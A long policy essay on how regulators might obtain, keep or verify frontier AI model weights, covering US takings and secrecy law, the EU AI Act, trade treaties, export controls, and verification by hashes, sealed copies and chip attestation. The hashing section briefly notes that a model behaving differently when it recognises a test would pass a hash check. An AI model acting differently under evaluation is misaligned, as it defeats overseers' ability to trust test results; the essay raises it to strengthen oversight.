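The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Weights are probably property for this purpose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the amendment, and a closed model's weights are valuable partly because the developer keeps them secret.

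Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. The EPA wanted to use the data when assessing rivals' products and to publish some of it. The Court's decision depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA would keep data marked as trade secrets confidential and would not use it for another company's application without consent. Breaking this guarantee could be a taking. When Monsanto submitted data after that period, it knew the data would have less protection but still applied because it wanted permission to sell pesticides. The government owed Monsanto nothing for using or publishing this later data, because the exchange was voluntary.

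This is the best precedent for a regulator that wants weights without paying for them. Suppose Congress required approval for the most dangerous models and announced that every applicant must deposit a sealed copy for retesting. Heron's developer would know the terms before applying and would get permission to release the model in return. The developer would have little basis for a claim if the custodian kept to those terms.

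*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits this argument. A programme to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% one year and 30% the next. When Marvin and Laura Horne refused, officials fined them about $480,000 for the value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled that the set-aside requirement was a taking of property, just as seizing a grower's land would be. The government argued that the growers had chosen to enter the raisin market, as Monsanto had chosen to sell pesticides. The Court replied that selling raisins, unlike selling a dangerous pesticide, is not a benefit the government can attach conditions to.

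A frontier model is like the raisins in *Horne* in that developers can now release one without a federal licence. But a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon is easier to compare with a pesticide. Congress would have a stronger case if it limited the deposit to models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities. A rule that covered every chatbot, including a harmless maths tutor, would invite a comparison with *Horne*. The programme in S. 2938 grants no formal approval, so the two sides would probably argue over whether *Horne* or the pesticide case applied.

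*Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023) is closer still, because it concerned compulsory deposit. Federal law requires publishers to give the Library of Congress two copies of each work they publish in the United States. Valancourt, a small Virginia press that revives rare fiction and prints books as customers order them, received a demand for copies of more than 300 titles and faced fines if it refused. The appeals court in Washington ruled that the demand was an unconstitutional taking. Copyright now exists as soon as an author writes a work down, so Valancourt got nothing in return for its books. The government argued that Valancourt could avoid the duty by giving up its copyrights, but the court did not consider this a real choice, partly because there was no simple way to do it.

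| Case | What the owner had to give | What it got in return | Was it a taking? | Closest scheme for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Monsanto*, for data submitted after September 1978 | Test data | Permission to sell a pesticide | No | Deposit as an announced condition of approving a dangerous model |
| *Horne* | Part of the raisin crop | The ability to sell the rest | Yes | Deposit as a condition of selling any AI model |
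| *Valancourt* | Printed books | Nothing it did not already have | Yes | Order to deposit a model already lawfully on sale |

The government could argue that a developer that deposits weights still has its own file, whereas a raisin grower loses the raisins and Valancourt would have lost printed copies that cost money to make. *Monsanto* is a partial answer, because a trade secret can lose its value when others learn it, even if the owner keeps the original. Letting outside researchers run the model for months would reveal much more than a sealed deposit, which reveals very little. No court has decided at what point copying a weights file becomes a taking.

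Even if a court found a taking, the payment might be small. Compensation depends on what the owner loses, not what the government gains. If the custodian stores Heron safely and the developer goes on selling access, the obvious losses are some staff time and a few drives. The developer could also claim that the added risk of theft makes its model worth less. If Heron is worth $200 million and the yearly risk of theft from a custodian is the illustrative 3%, the expected loss is $6 million a year. Offline storage, with a risk of 0.3%, would reduce it to $600,000. A court might dismiss these estimates as speculative. But if the government used its copy instead of buying a licence, the developer could cite the fees it had lost.

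Takings law would seldom stop the government from requiring a deposit. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block the EPA from using the company's data, because the company could sue for money afterwards. Takings law also might not help a developer whose weights were stolen from the custodian, since courts usually don't treat an accident as a taking. The developer might sue for negligence instead, but federal law protects many of the government's policy choices from such claims, and an agency could argue that this protection covers its security arrangements.

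### Secrecy duties and use by other agencies

Members of the public would have little chance of getting the weights under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Closed weights would easily meet this standard. Test results and records of who opened the deposit might not, in which case outsiders could use them to monitor the custodian.

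The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. That duty comes from the Trade Secrets Act, under which a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a company cannot sue directly under this criminal law, but it can ask a court to block an agency disclosure that would violate it.

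These laws mainly concern disclosure. They do not generally restrict how an agency uses the information. A regulator that had tested Heron for safety could therefore, as far as these laws are concerned, also use it to write reports or search for flaws in a rival's software. It is unclear whether sending the weights to another federal agency counts as a disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act. Even if it does, a later statute or a valid regulation could authorise the transfer.

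The Act, the main law on businesses' secrets, mostly covers federal officers and employees. Another gap is that it might not apply to staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos, who work for the contractor that runs the laboratory. Their contracts, security clearances and other criminal laws would still restrict what they could do with the weights.

The DPA has its own secrecy rule, and breaking it carries a maximum fine of $10,000, which H.R. 7688 would raise to $100,000. The president can lift the rule after deciding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defence, so it might not protect a developer when protection is most needed.

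No general federal law therefore stops a copy of model weights held for safety purposes from passing to military or intelligence users. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could negotiate limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance because the Pentagon needed its cooperation. If another agency had already held Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have asked that agency for a copy. Contract terms might still have given Anthropic a legal claim, but it could not have monitored or switched off a copy on a classified military network.

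Congress has strictly limited how officials may use other information the government collects. Federal law lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics, and bars other agencies from using them against the people who gave them. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 restricts how officials may use security information that companies volunteer. A law on model weights could adopt either approach.

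Congress can remove such limits. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census data for the war effort, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington. A developer that deposits weights under strict conditions has to consider what a future Congress might permit in an emergency. Under *Monsanto*, the developer could claim compensation if the government broke a clear promise in the original law, but compensation would not undo any military use of the weights.

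### The First Amendment

Developers could also argue that a compulsory deposit violates their freedom of speech. American courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer might claim the same protection for weights, which reflect its decisions about what a model should output or refuse. Rozenshtein notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, although several justices doubted how far this should extend.

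Critics reply that weights are much less like speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, while nobody reads a trillion numbers for their message. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's answers are not its developer's speech either, because the developer does not choose or intend each one. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment does protect many of these answers, partly because users have a right to receive information. Neither argument settles whether the First Amendment protects the weights themselves. Courts can also allow the government to regulate code for what it does, as in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which upheld a ban on distributing a program that broke the copy protection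 on DVDs.

A developer has a weaker objection to a confidential deposit than to a ban on publishing weights, because it can still release its model and say what it likes, and nobody would take the sealed copy for a statement of its views. It would have a stronger objection if officials demanded that it retrain the model to express views it rejects, as Rozenshtein feared might happen to Anthropic.

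Another line of cases concerns forced disclosure to the government. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must confidentially report their major donors. The state had collected the names from thousands of charities but rarely used them to start investigations, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. The case was about freedom of association, so a developer could not rely on it directly. But a judge might also object to an agency that collected every model in case it became useful and then failed to protect the copies.

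The First Amendment matters most if a developer must deposit a copy before releasing its model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, provides a template. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and it required the court to rule promptly. S. 2938 has no such deadline, which would strengthen a developer's case.

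### What a statute would need to contain

Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing a new law instead of relying on a broad reading of the DPA. The law should state plainly that the agency may require a copy of the weights and keep it for a fixed period, and it should define what else must be deposited. This would answer the major questions objection and prevent arguments about whether "information" includes a working model.

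The deposit should be a condition of approval for models that meet a published test of dangerous capabilities, so that the government can rely on *Monsanto*. Models already on sale need separate treatment, since their developers released them without agreeing to these terms. Congress could exempt them until their next major version or pay for the copies. Paying might be cheap, because the developers would keep their weights.

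A developer should have a chance to object before it hands anything over. An independent judge could have, for example, ten days to decide whether the model is covered and whether the agency needs every item it requested. If the agency misses its own deadline for accepting a deposit, the developer should be free to release the model. In an emergency, officials could leave a sealed copy with a neutral trustee while the judge considers the objection, which would preserve the evidence without letting the agency run the model.

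The limits on use need to be stricter than those in the Trade Secrets Act. The statute should name the permitted tests and investigations, and forbid transfers to military, intelligence or research users without the developer's written consent. A general exception for national security would defeat this rule, since officials could describe almost any use of a powerful model as a matter of national security. If the Pentagon wanted the model, it would have to negotiate a contract or use any separate power Congress had given it. The criminal penalties should cover contractors as well as federal employees.

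Developers also need a way to enforce the limits. The law could let them see a record of each time a copy is opened, sue to stop an unauthorised use, and recover a fixed minimum payment if one occurs. Congress could also make the government liable for the fall in the model's value if a copy is stolen, without requiring the developer to prove negligence. The cost could be enormous, but the liability would give the agency a financial reason to delete old copies. The duty to protect and destroy the copies should continue after the programme ends.

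## European powers, trade treaties and export controls

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had an express power to demand access to the weights of general-purpose AI models sold in the EU. American regulators have no express power of this kind. It is less clear whether the Commission may take and keep a copy. A developer might also resist a foreign regulator's demand by citing a trade treaty, or have to refuse because its own government restricts exports of the model.

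### Information and access under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval, so the Commission would have no approved March version of Heron to preserve. Heron's developer would still have to write technical documentation and, if the model were capable enough to pose "systemic risk", assess and reduce its dangers. The Commission's AI Office can also investigate a model that is already on sale.

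It would usually start by asking for information. Article 91 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*) covers the developer's documentation and any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement. The Commission could easily use it to obtain the hashes of Heron's files. Obtaining the files themselves would be harder, because Article 92 deals separately with access to models and would have little purpose if Article 91 already covered that access.

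The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as of July 2026, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access to the model through APIs, the interfaces other programs use to interact with it, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

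The rules for applying Article 92 mention weights, although the article itself does not. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists weights separately from source code, along with the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

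The Commission seems to have the better argument about the scope of Article 92. The word "including" suggests that source code is only an example, and the article's purpose is to evaluate the model itself. A developer could still argue that the Commission has gone too far, since implementing rules may not enlarge the law they implement.

A developer that refused an access order could be fined. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. The developer could challenge an access order in the EU's courts, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless a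 judge suspended the order.

### Whether access includes a copy

The implementing regulation has no clause on copying, returning or keeping weights. But it lets the Commission decide the technical means and conditions of access, and it forbids constraints that would materially impede an evaluation. Both provisions support the case for a copy. If the Commission suspected that Heron's developer was manipulating tests on its own servers, it could reasonably ask to run the model elsewhere.

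However, EU law usually states when officials may take copies. Competition inspectors, for example, have an explicit right to copy a company's records. The AI Act itself distinguishes between access and copying. In Article 78, a clause on police and immigration authorities' AI systems lets supervisors either access certain documents or obtain a copy, while Article 92 provides only for access. A court might well allow a temporary copy for a particular evaluation but not a permanent one.

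Article 78 is the stronger obstacle to a permanent copy. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only what is strictly necessary, and have adequate cybersecurity. They must also delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This duty is hard to reconcile with a reference copy, which a regulator stores in case it becomes useful. The American bill S. 2938 has no such duty.

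The Commission could still argue that it needs to keep the weights for years. It has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend it further. If the Commission had tested Heron during an investigation, it could call the weights evidence until the deadline passed. It would have a much weaker reason to keep a model it had tested and found compliant, although it can reopen a closed case if the developer gave it misleading information.

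Two other provisions affect security. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the weights might go to a university or a private laboratory. The experts must follow the same rules as officials on necessity, cybersecurity and deletion, but the regulation sets no specific security standard for them. The Commission can also make a developer stop logging the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions and preparing for them. But it removes the developer's record of whether someone copied the weights, so the Commission would need to keep a reliable log itself.

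### Source code in high-risk systems

The Act has a narrower rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 74(13), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, national authorities can see the source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted tests based on the developer's data and documents, or found those tests insufficient.

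This rule probably does not cover weights. An annex to the Act gives the bodies that certify some high-risk systems access to "trained models" and their "relevant parameters", and weights are parameters. The drafters apparently did not think "source code" included them. The question matters little in practice for now, because amendments in 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

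The 27 member states are also unlikely to each need a copy. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and national authorities can ask it to assess suspected breaches. The original Article 75 gave the AI Office 30 days to send a national authority any model information the Office considered relevant. For Heron, that information could be a test result, so the weights could stay where they were.

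### Source code clauses in trade treaties

Several trade agreements bar governments from demanding source code from each other's companies. Negotiators wanted to stop countries from making foreign firms reveal trade secrets in return for market access.

| Clause | Where it applies | What a government may not demand | Main exceptions for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | The United States, Mexico and Canada | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | A specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
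| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | A group of mostly Pacific countries, including Japan and Australia, and the United Kingdom | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Software used for critical infrastructure |
| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207 | The EU and the United Kingdom | Source code, whether or not it is a condition of sale | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |

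None of these agreements would help an American developer against the Commission or the British government. Each protects only companies from its own member countries, and the United States belongs only to the USMCA. The French developer Mistral could cite Article 207 against a British demand, and a Canadian developer could cite the USMCA against an American one. Even then, the company could not bring a case under these clauses itself and would have to persuade its government to do so. Law360's *US Not Renewing USMCA, But Deal Still In Force For Now* reports that the United States declined to renew the USMCA in July 2026 without ending it.

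No trade panel is known to have decided whether weights count as source code. Under the ordinary meaning of the term they do not, because weights are produced by training rather than written by people. Developers have a better argument from the USMCA's reference to algorithms. The agreement describes an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, and a model's weights largely determine what its calculations produce. But the clause covers only an algorithm "expressed in" source code, and Heron's source code expresses only the general procedure, with the weights in a separate file. A developer could fairly reply that weights are worth more than most source code and that the clause exists to protect such secrets. A panel that put the clause's purpose above its wording might agree.

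The rest of the deposit is more exposed to these clauses. The inference code is ordinary software, and even a chat template is often a short program. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by accepting the inference code as a compiled binary, since it only needs to run the code. However, its staff would find it harder to check a binary for malicious functions.

The timing of a demand for code also matters under the USMCA. If a journalist showed that a Canadian model had changed since its tests, American officials could demand its code for a specific investigation and require the developer to preserve it. A rule that every developer must deposit its code before release would be harder to fit within the treaty's exception for specific investigations and examinations, though a regulator might call each pre-release test an "examination". American support for clauses that restrict such demands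 has weakened. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

### American export controls

A developer that wants to cooperate may still need its government's permission to send weights abroad. The United States published its first specific control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Officials would apply a presumption of approval to a list of friendly countries and a presumption of denial to all others. The United Kingdom and Belgium were on the list, but Luxembourg, where the Commission has long had data centres, was not. A developer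 could therefore have had a good chance of a licence if the Commission stored the weights in Brussels, but a poor one if it stored them in Luxembourg.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and noted that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change removed the export category for weights. But the new rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. A regulator in Singapore might receive Heron's weights without an American licence but still need one for the chips to run them.

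The US government has also shown that it can restrict a single company's models at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

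Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented. Sagalow reported that the head of the department's export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

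These doubts would not help much if a developer had to deposit weights abroad, because sending a weights file to another country is much more like an ordinary export than answering questions over the internet is. Suppose the Commission had ordered Anthropic to deliver a copy of Fable 5 in Brussels on 15 June. Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply, and would have faced a European fine if it did not. The implementing regulation would have allowed it to ask for more time, but the Commission could have refused.

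Encryption might reduce the conflict. Under US export rules, sending unclassified software or technology abroad generally does not count as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Handing over the key can require the same permission as handing over the files. Heron's developer might therefore be able to leave an encrypted copy in Brussels without a licence, as long as nobody there could decrypt it alone. But if Washington later restricted the model, Europe could not lawfully get the key to its copy.

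### China's draft controls

China has proposed a broader system. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through an API, website or app. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Companies already have to register some transfers while the ministry prepares the final rules.

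The published accounts do not mention deposits with foreign regulators. A copy on a regulator's computer in Brussels would look more like an overseas deployment than the use of an app, so a Chinese developer would probably need to register the transfer or apply for a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data. If the ban took effect, a foreign regulator could test such a model through its public service, but the developer could not lawfully hand over the weights.

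The draft would exempt technology that is already public, such as the weights of open models, but developers may still have to complete paperwork in China before publishing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

### One model in three markets

Suppose Heron's developer is American and sells the model in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. After the journalist's story in May, several bodies might want the weights.

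| Body | Basis for a request | What the developer could refuse | How long the body could keep a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | A subpoena in an investigation | Anything irrelevant or outside the agency's authority | It should return the original after the investigation but may keep copies it made |
| CAISI, the US testing body | A voluntary agreement | Everything | As long as the agreement allows |
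| European Commission | An evaluation under Article 92 | Probably a permanent copy, but not access | As long as the evaluation or enforcement requires |
| UK AI Security Institute | A voluntary agreement | Everything | As long as the agreement allows |

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can require services covered by the Online Safety Act 2023 to show it how their algorithms work, including through a test it views remotely. This might help Ofcom investigate a chatbot on a social network, but a demonstration gives it much less than a copy of the model's weights would.

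Only the Commission could therefore require access to Heron's weights as part of a general programme of model evaluation. If other governments passed similar laws, the number of copies would grow. On the earlier illustrative figures, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 10.6% with three separate custodians, compared with 4.9% with a single shared one.

A shared custodian in the United States would be the simplest to set up for an American model, because the weights would not have to leave the country. European and British officials could visit, or send tests and receive the results, but they would need the US government's permission. The order to Anthropic applied to foreign people inside the United States as well as abroad, so a similar order could bar these officials from the building and block their remote tests. If three governments each held a share of the key, the host could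 not open the deposit alone, but it could still deny the others access.

A custodian in Europe would give the Commission reliable access, but the developer would need any licence that American law required, and US officials would have to trust a foreign host with one of their country's most valuable models. A custodian in either place would also need to hold every regional version. If Heron had different weights or filters in Europe, the Commission could not learn much about the product Europeans use from a copy of the American version.

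Governments could reduce the need for copies by recognising each other's assessments. American and European medicines regulators already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so both don't have to visit the same sites. The AI Act lets the EU make similar agreements that allow foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems. General-purpose models are harder to include, because none of the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom yet issues an approval that the others could accept.

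Regulators could start by sharing test results and the hash of the tested files. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately. If British evaluators tested Heron in March, the Commission could use the hash to check that the European service had the same weights, then decide which tests it still needed to run. The developer should make sure any such agreement covers only results and hashes, because Article 78 refers to confidential information in general and the Commission could otherwise argue that it may pass on the weights too.

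## Keeping the weights with the developer: hashes, sealed copies and attestation

Regulators that exchange only hashes and test results don't have to move weights between countries. A single regulator can likewise leave Heron's weights with the developer and keep something useless to a thief, most simply a 32-byte hash. A regulator that wants more than a hash can order the developer to preserve the approved files, require signed statements from the chips that run the model, ask for mathematical proofs, or send inspectors to work inside the company.

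### Keeping only a hash

Under the lightest arrangement, the regulator keeps only the hash from March, and an inspector later compares it with a hash of the file on the developer's servers. SHA-256 processes a file 64 bytes at a time and mixes each piece into a running result. One altered digit therefore affects every later step and changes about half of the 256 bits in the final hash. A developer would have to try about 2<sup>128</sup> files, or 3 followed by 38 zeros, to find two versions of Heron with the same hash, which no computer can do.

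A hash shows whether the weights have changed, but not by how much. The inspector would see two unrelated strings of characters whether the developer had altered one weight by a trillionth or trained away every refusal. Nor does a match prove that the model behaves well. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company had programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a hash of it would have matched. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also pass a hash check, but a regulator with a working copy could at least try again with tests that are harder to recognise.

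Harmless conversions, such as rounding the weights or rearranging them for a new chip, also change the hash. The simplest solution is to record the hash of every version the developer plans to serve. If the developer adds a version later, an inspector can repeat the conversion on the approved file and compare the hashes, provided the conversion program gives exactly the same output every time.

The most serious weakness is still that a developer could keep the approved file on every server and load a different model into memory. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) suggest giving the hash to the company that supplies the computing power. When the developer sets up its service, that company would hash the file. If the hashes differed, it would refuse to run the file and alert the authorities.

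This depends on the supplier being independent of the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it. The method fails completely if the developer runs the model on its own hardware, as Google does. In that case, Chan and colleagues would compare the service's outputs with those from a copy of the weights. They think an outsider can do little if only the developer has a copy.

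### Checking a random sample

At an assumed one gigabyte per second, an inspector could hash Kimi K3's entire 1.56-terabyte download in 26 minutes. But a large service may run on thousands of servers, so the inspector can save time by checking only part of each file. In March, the evaluator would divide the file into blocks and record a hash for each one. Kimi K3 would have 1.56 million one-megabyte blocks, and the list of hashes would take up 50 megabytes.

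Suppose the developer has altered 1% of the blocks. A random block then has a 99% chance of being unaltered, and the chance that 300 random blocks are all unaltered is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The inspector therefore discovers the change with this probability:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The inspector has to read only 0.3 gigabytes. But if the developer altered just one block in 10,000, the same sample would reveal the change only 3% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 30,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every block, so checking a handful would be enough to reveal it. Sampling would miss an adapter stored in a separate file, because the original blocks stay the same, so the inspector also has to check which files the server loads.

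The inspector can sample servers in the same way. Checking 30 would probably be enough to detect a different model running on 10% of the servers. The inspector should choose them at the last moment so that nobody can prepare them.

### What a model registry would record

A government could keep these hashes in a national register of models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the best-known proposal for such a register, recommends a confidential database in which developers must enter each qualifying model before deployment. Each entry would give the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, a general description of its architecture, the developer's security standards and any evaluation results. The paper's summary does not list a hash of the weights among the contents.

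Officials could use such a register to learn that Heron exists and how large it is, but not whether the May file is identical to the March file. Adding a 64-character hash would take almost no effort. The developer would then have to update the entry whenever the weights changed, but McKernon and colleagues ask for updates only twice a year. They would also let developers keep entries for only the most capable models in a family, which could leave out the smaller versions that many people use.

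*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious register of models, audits and findings. A user would receive cryptographic evidence that an answer came from a model on the register. A hash alone can't provide this because the user never sees the weights file, so the service would also need attestation or a mathematical proof.

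### A sealed copy that the developer must preserve

A hash is of little use for retesting if the developer deletes Heron's March version in June. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep a sealed copy, offline and unchanged, for as long as a government custodian would have kept one. The regulator would still hold only the hash, manifest and test results. When it needed the model, its staff would visit the developer's site, check the copy against the hash and run it there on an isolated machine.

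American drug regulation has a similar rule. Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a generic drug, it usually wants evidence that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some manufacturers had submitted the brand-name drug for these tests in place of their own. The FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) requires companies and laboratories to keep reserve samples of the products used in certain studies. They must keep enough for the agency to repeat its standard tests five times, and they must store the samples for at least five years after approval.

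A manufacturer that runs its own study keeps the sample, but often it pays an outside laboratory to run the study, and then the laboratory keeps it. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* says the manufacturer should not set the reserve samples aside before sending the drug for testing, because it could keep something different from what the laboratory tests. The laboratory may pay an independent company to store the samples, and it must transfer them to an independent party if it goes out of business, according to the rule's text on LegalFix, a legal reference site.

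The FDA needs these precautions because a pill can't be hashed. Heron's developer could keep its own copy of the weights without the same risk of substitution, because the regulator could check that copy against the hash from March. But the hash doesn't prevent loss, which is a problem even for drugs. According to the FDA's *Retention Samples*, one of the most common findings when FDA investigators inspect these studies is that the testing facility had no samples.

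A regulator can check remotely that the developer still has Heron. While the evaluator has access to the file in March, it picks 60 random numbers and, for each one, calculates the hash of that number followed by the whole file. It keeps the numbers and hashes secret. Every month for five years, it sends the developer one of the numbers and asks for the matching hash, which the developer can calculate only if it has the complete file. The number has to come before the file because, if it came afterwards, the developer could hash the file once, save the intermediate result, delete the weights, and still answer correctly.

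If the copy is missing, the regulator can prove that the developer broke its duty, but it cannot retest the model. The penalty must therefore be severe enough that losing the copy is never worthwhile. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company or laboratory refuses to hand over the reserve samples. A regulator could likewise suspend Heron's approval until it had tested the current version from the beginning. In a lawsuit, an American federal court can let a jury assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to keep it from the other side. An accidental loss would not justify that assumption, so the developer should keep a second copy at another site.

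A developer might also withhold the copy without destroying it. It could spend months contesting the regulator's request in court, or insist on seeing the test questions first. A custodian with its own copy and a machine that can run it could start testing as soon as the key holders agreed. The regulator could reduce the risk of loss by storing an encrypted copy and leaving the key with the developer. A fire at the developer's site would then be less likely to destroy the only copy, and a thief who stole the regulator's copy couldn't use it without the key. But the developer could still lose the key or refuse to use it.

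A sealed copy adds little to the risk of theft, because it is one more offline copy at a company that already runs the model on many connected machines. It would help keep a service running only if someone else received it when the developer failed. The FDA's rule on laboratories that close could serve as a template for this transfer.

### Attestation from the chips that run the model

The regulator can use a server's chip to check which file the server has loaded. Some processors have an enclave, an area of memory that the chip encrypts so that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature.

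*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses enclaves to connect a model's test results to its later answers. If the model needs rounding, the developer can first send it, encrypted, to an enclave, which rounds the weights, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the rounded version came from the original. Others can then verify this harmless conversion without seeing the weights.

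For the audit, the developer loads the encrypted model into a new enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and code. Neither can see what the other supplied. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When the developer later serves the model, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from that of the audited model. A user sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the answer to the model and its score.

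Heron's regulator would hold only these signed statements. An inspector could pose as a customer, request a statement with each answer, and learn which weights had produced it. The developer could not fool the inspector by putting a decoy file on the server's disk. It could still serve some customers from outside the enclave, but their answers would arrive without a valid statement. Ordinary users would not notice unless their software checked for one.

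The prototype ran a model far smaller than a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and rounded the weights to 4 bits to save memory. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the kind of chip that normally runs these models. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a graphics chip accounted for most of the remaining difference. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip.

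Rounding also affected the results. The version in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the 16-bit version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. A regulator that approved the rounded version would need separate evidence about the full one. Enclaves on graphics chips would avoid much of this, and the researchers expect them to reduce the overhead to about five times. When they wrote, such an enclave could not extend across several chips, as a model as large as Kimi K3 would require. Nvidia has since begun to support groups of linked chips, but no one appears to have published the cost of auditing a frontier model this way.

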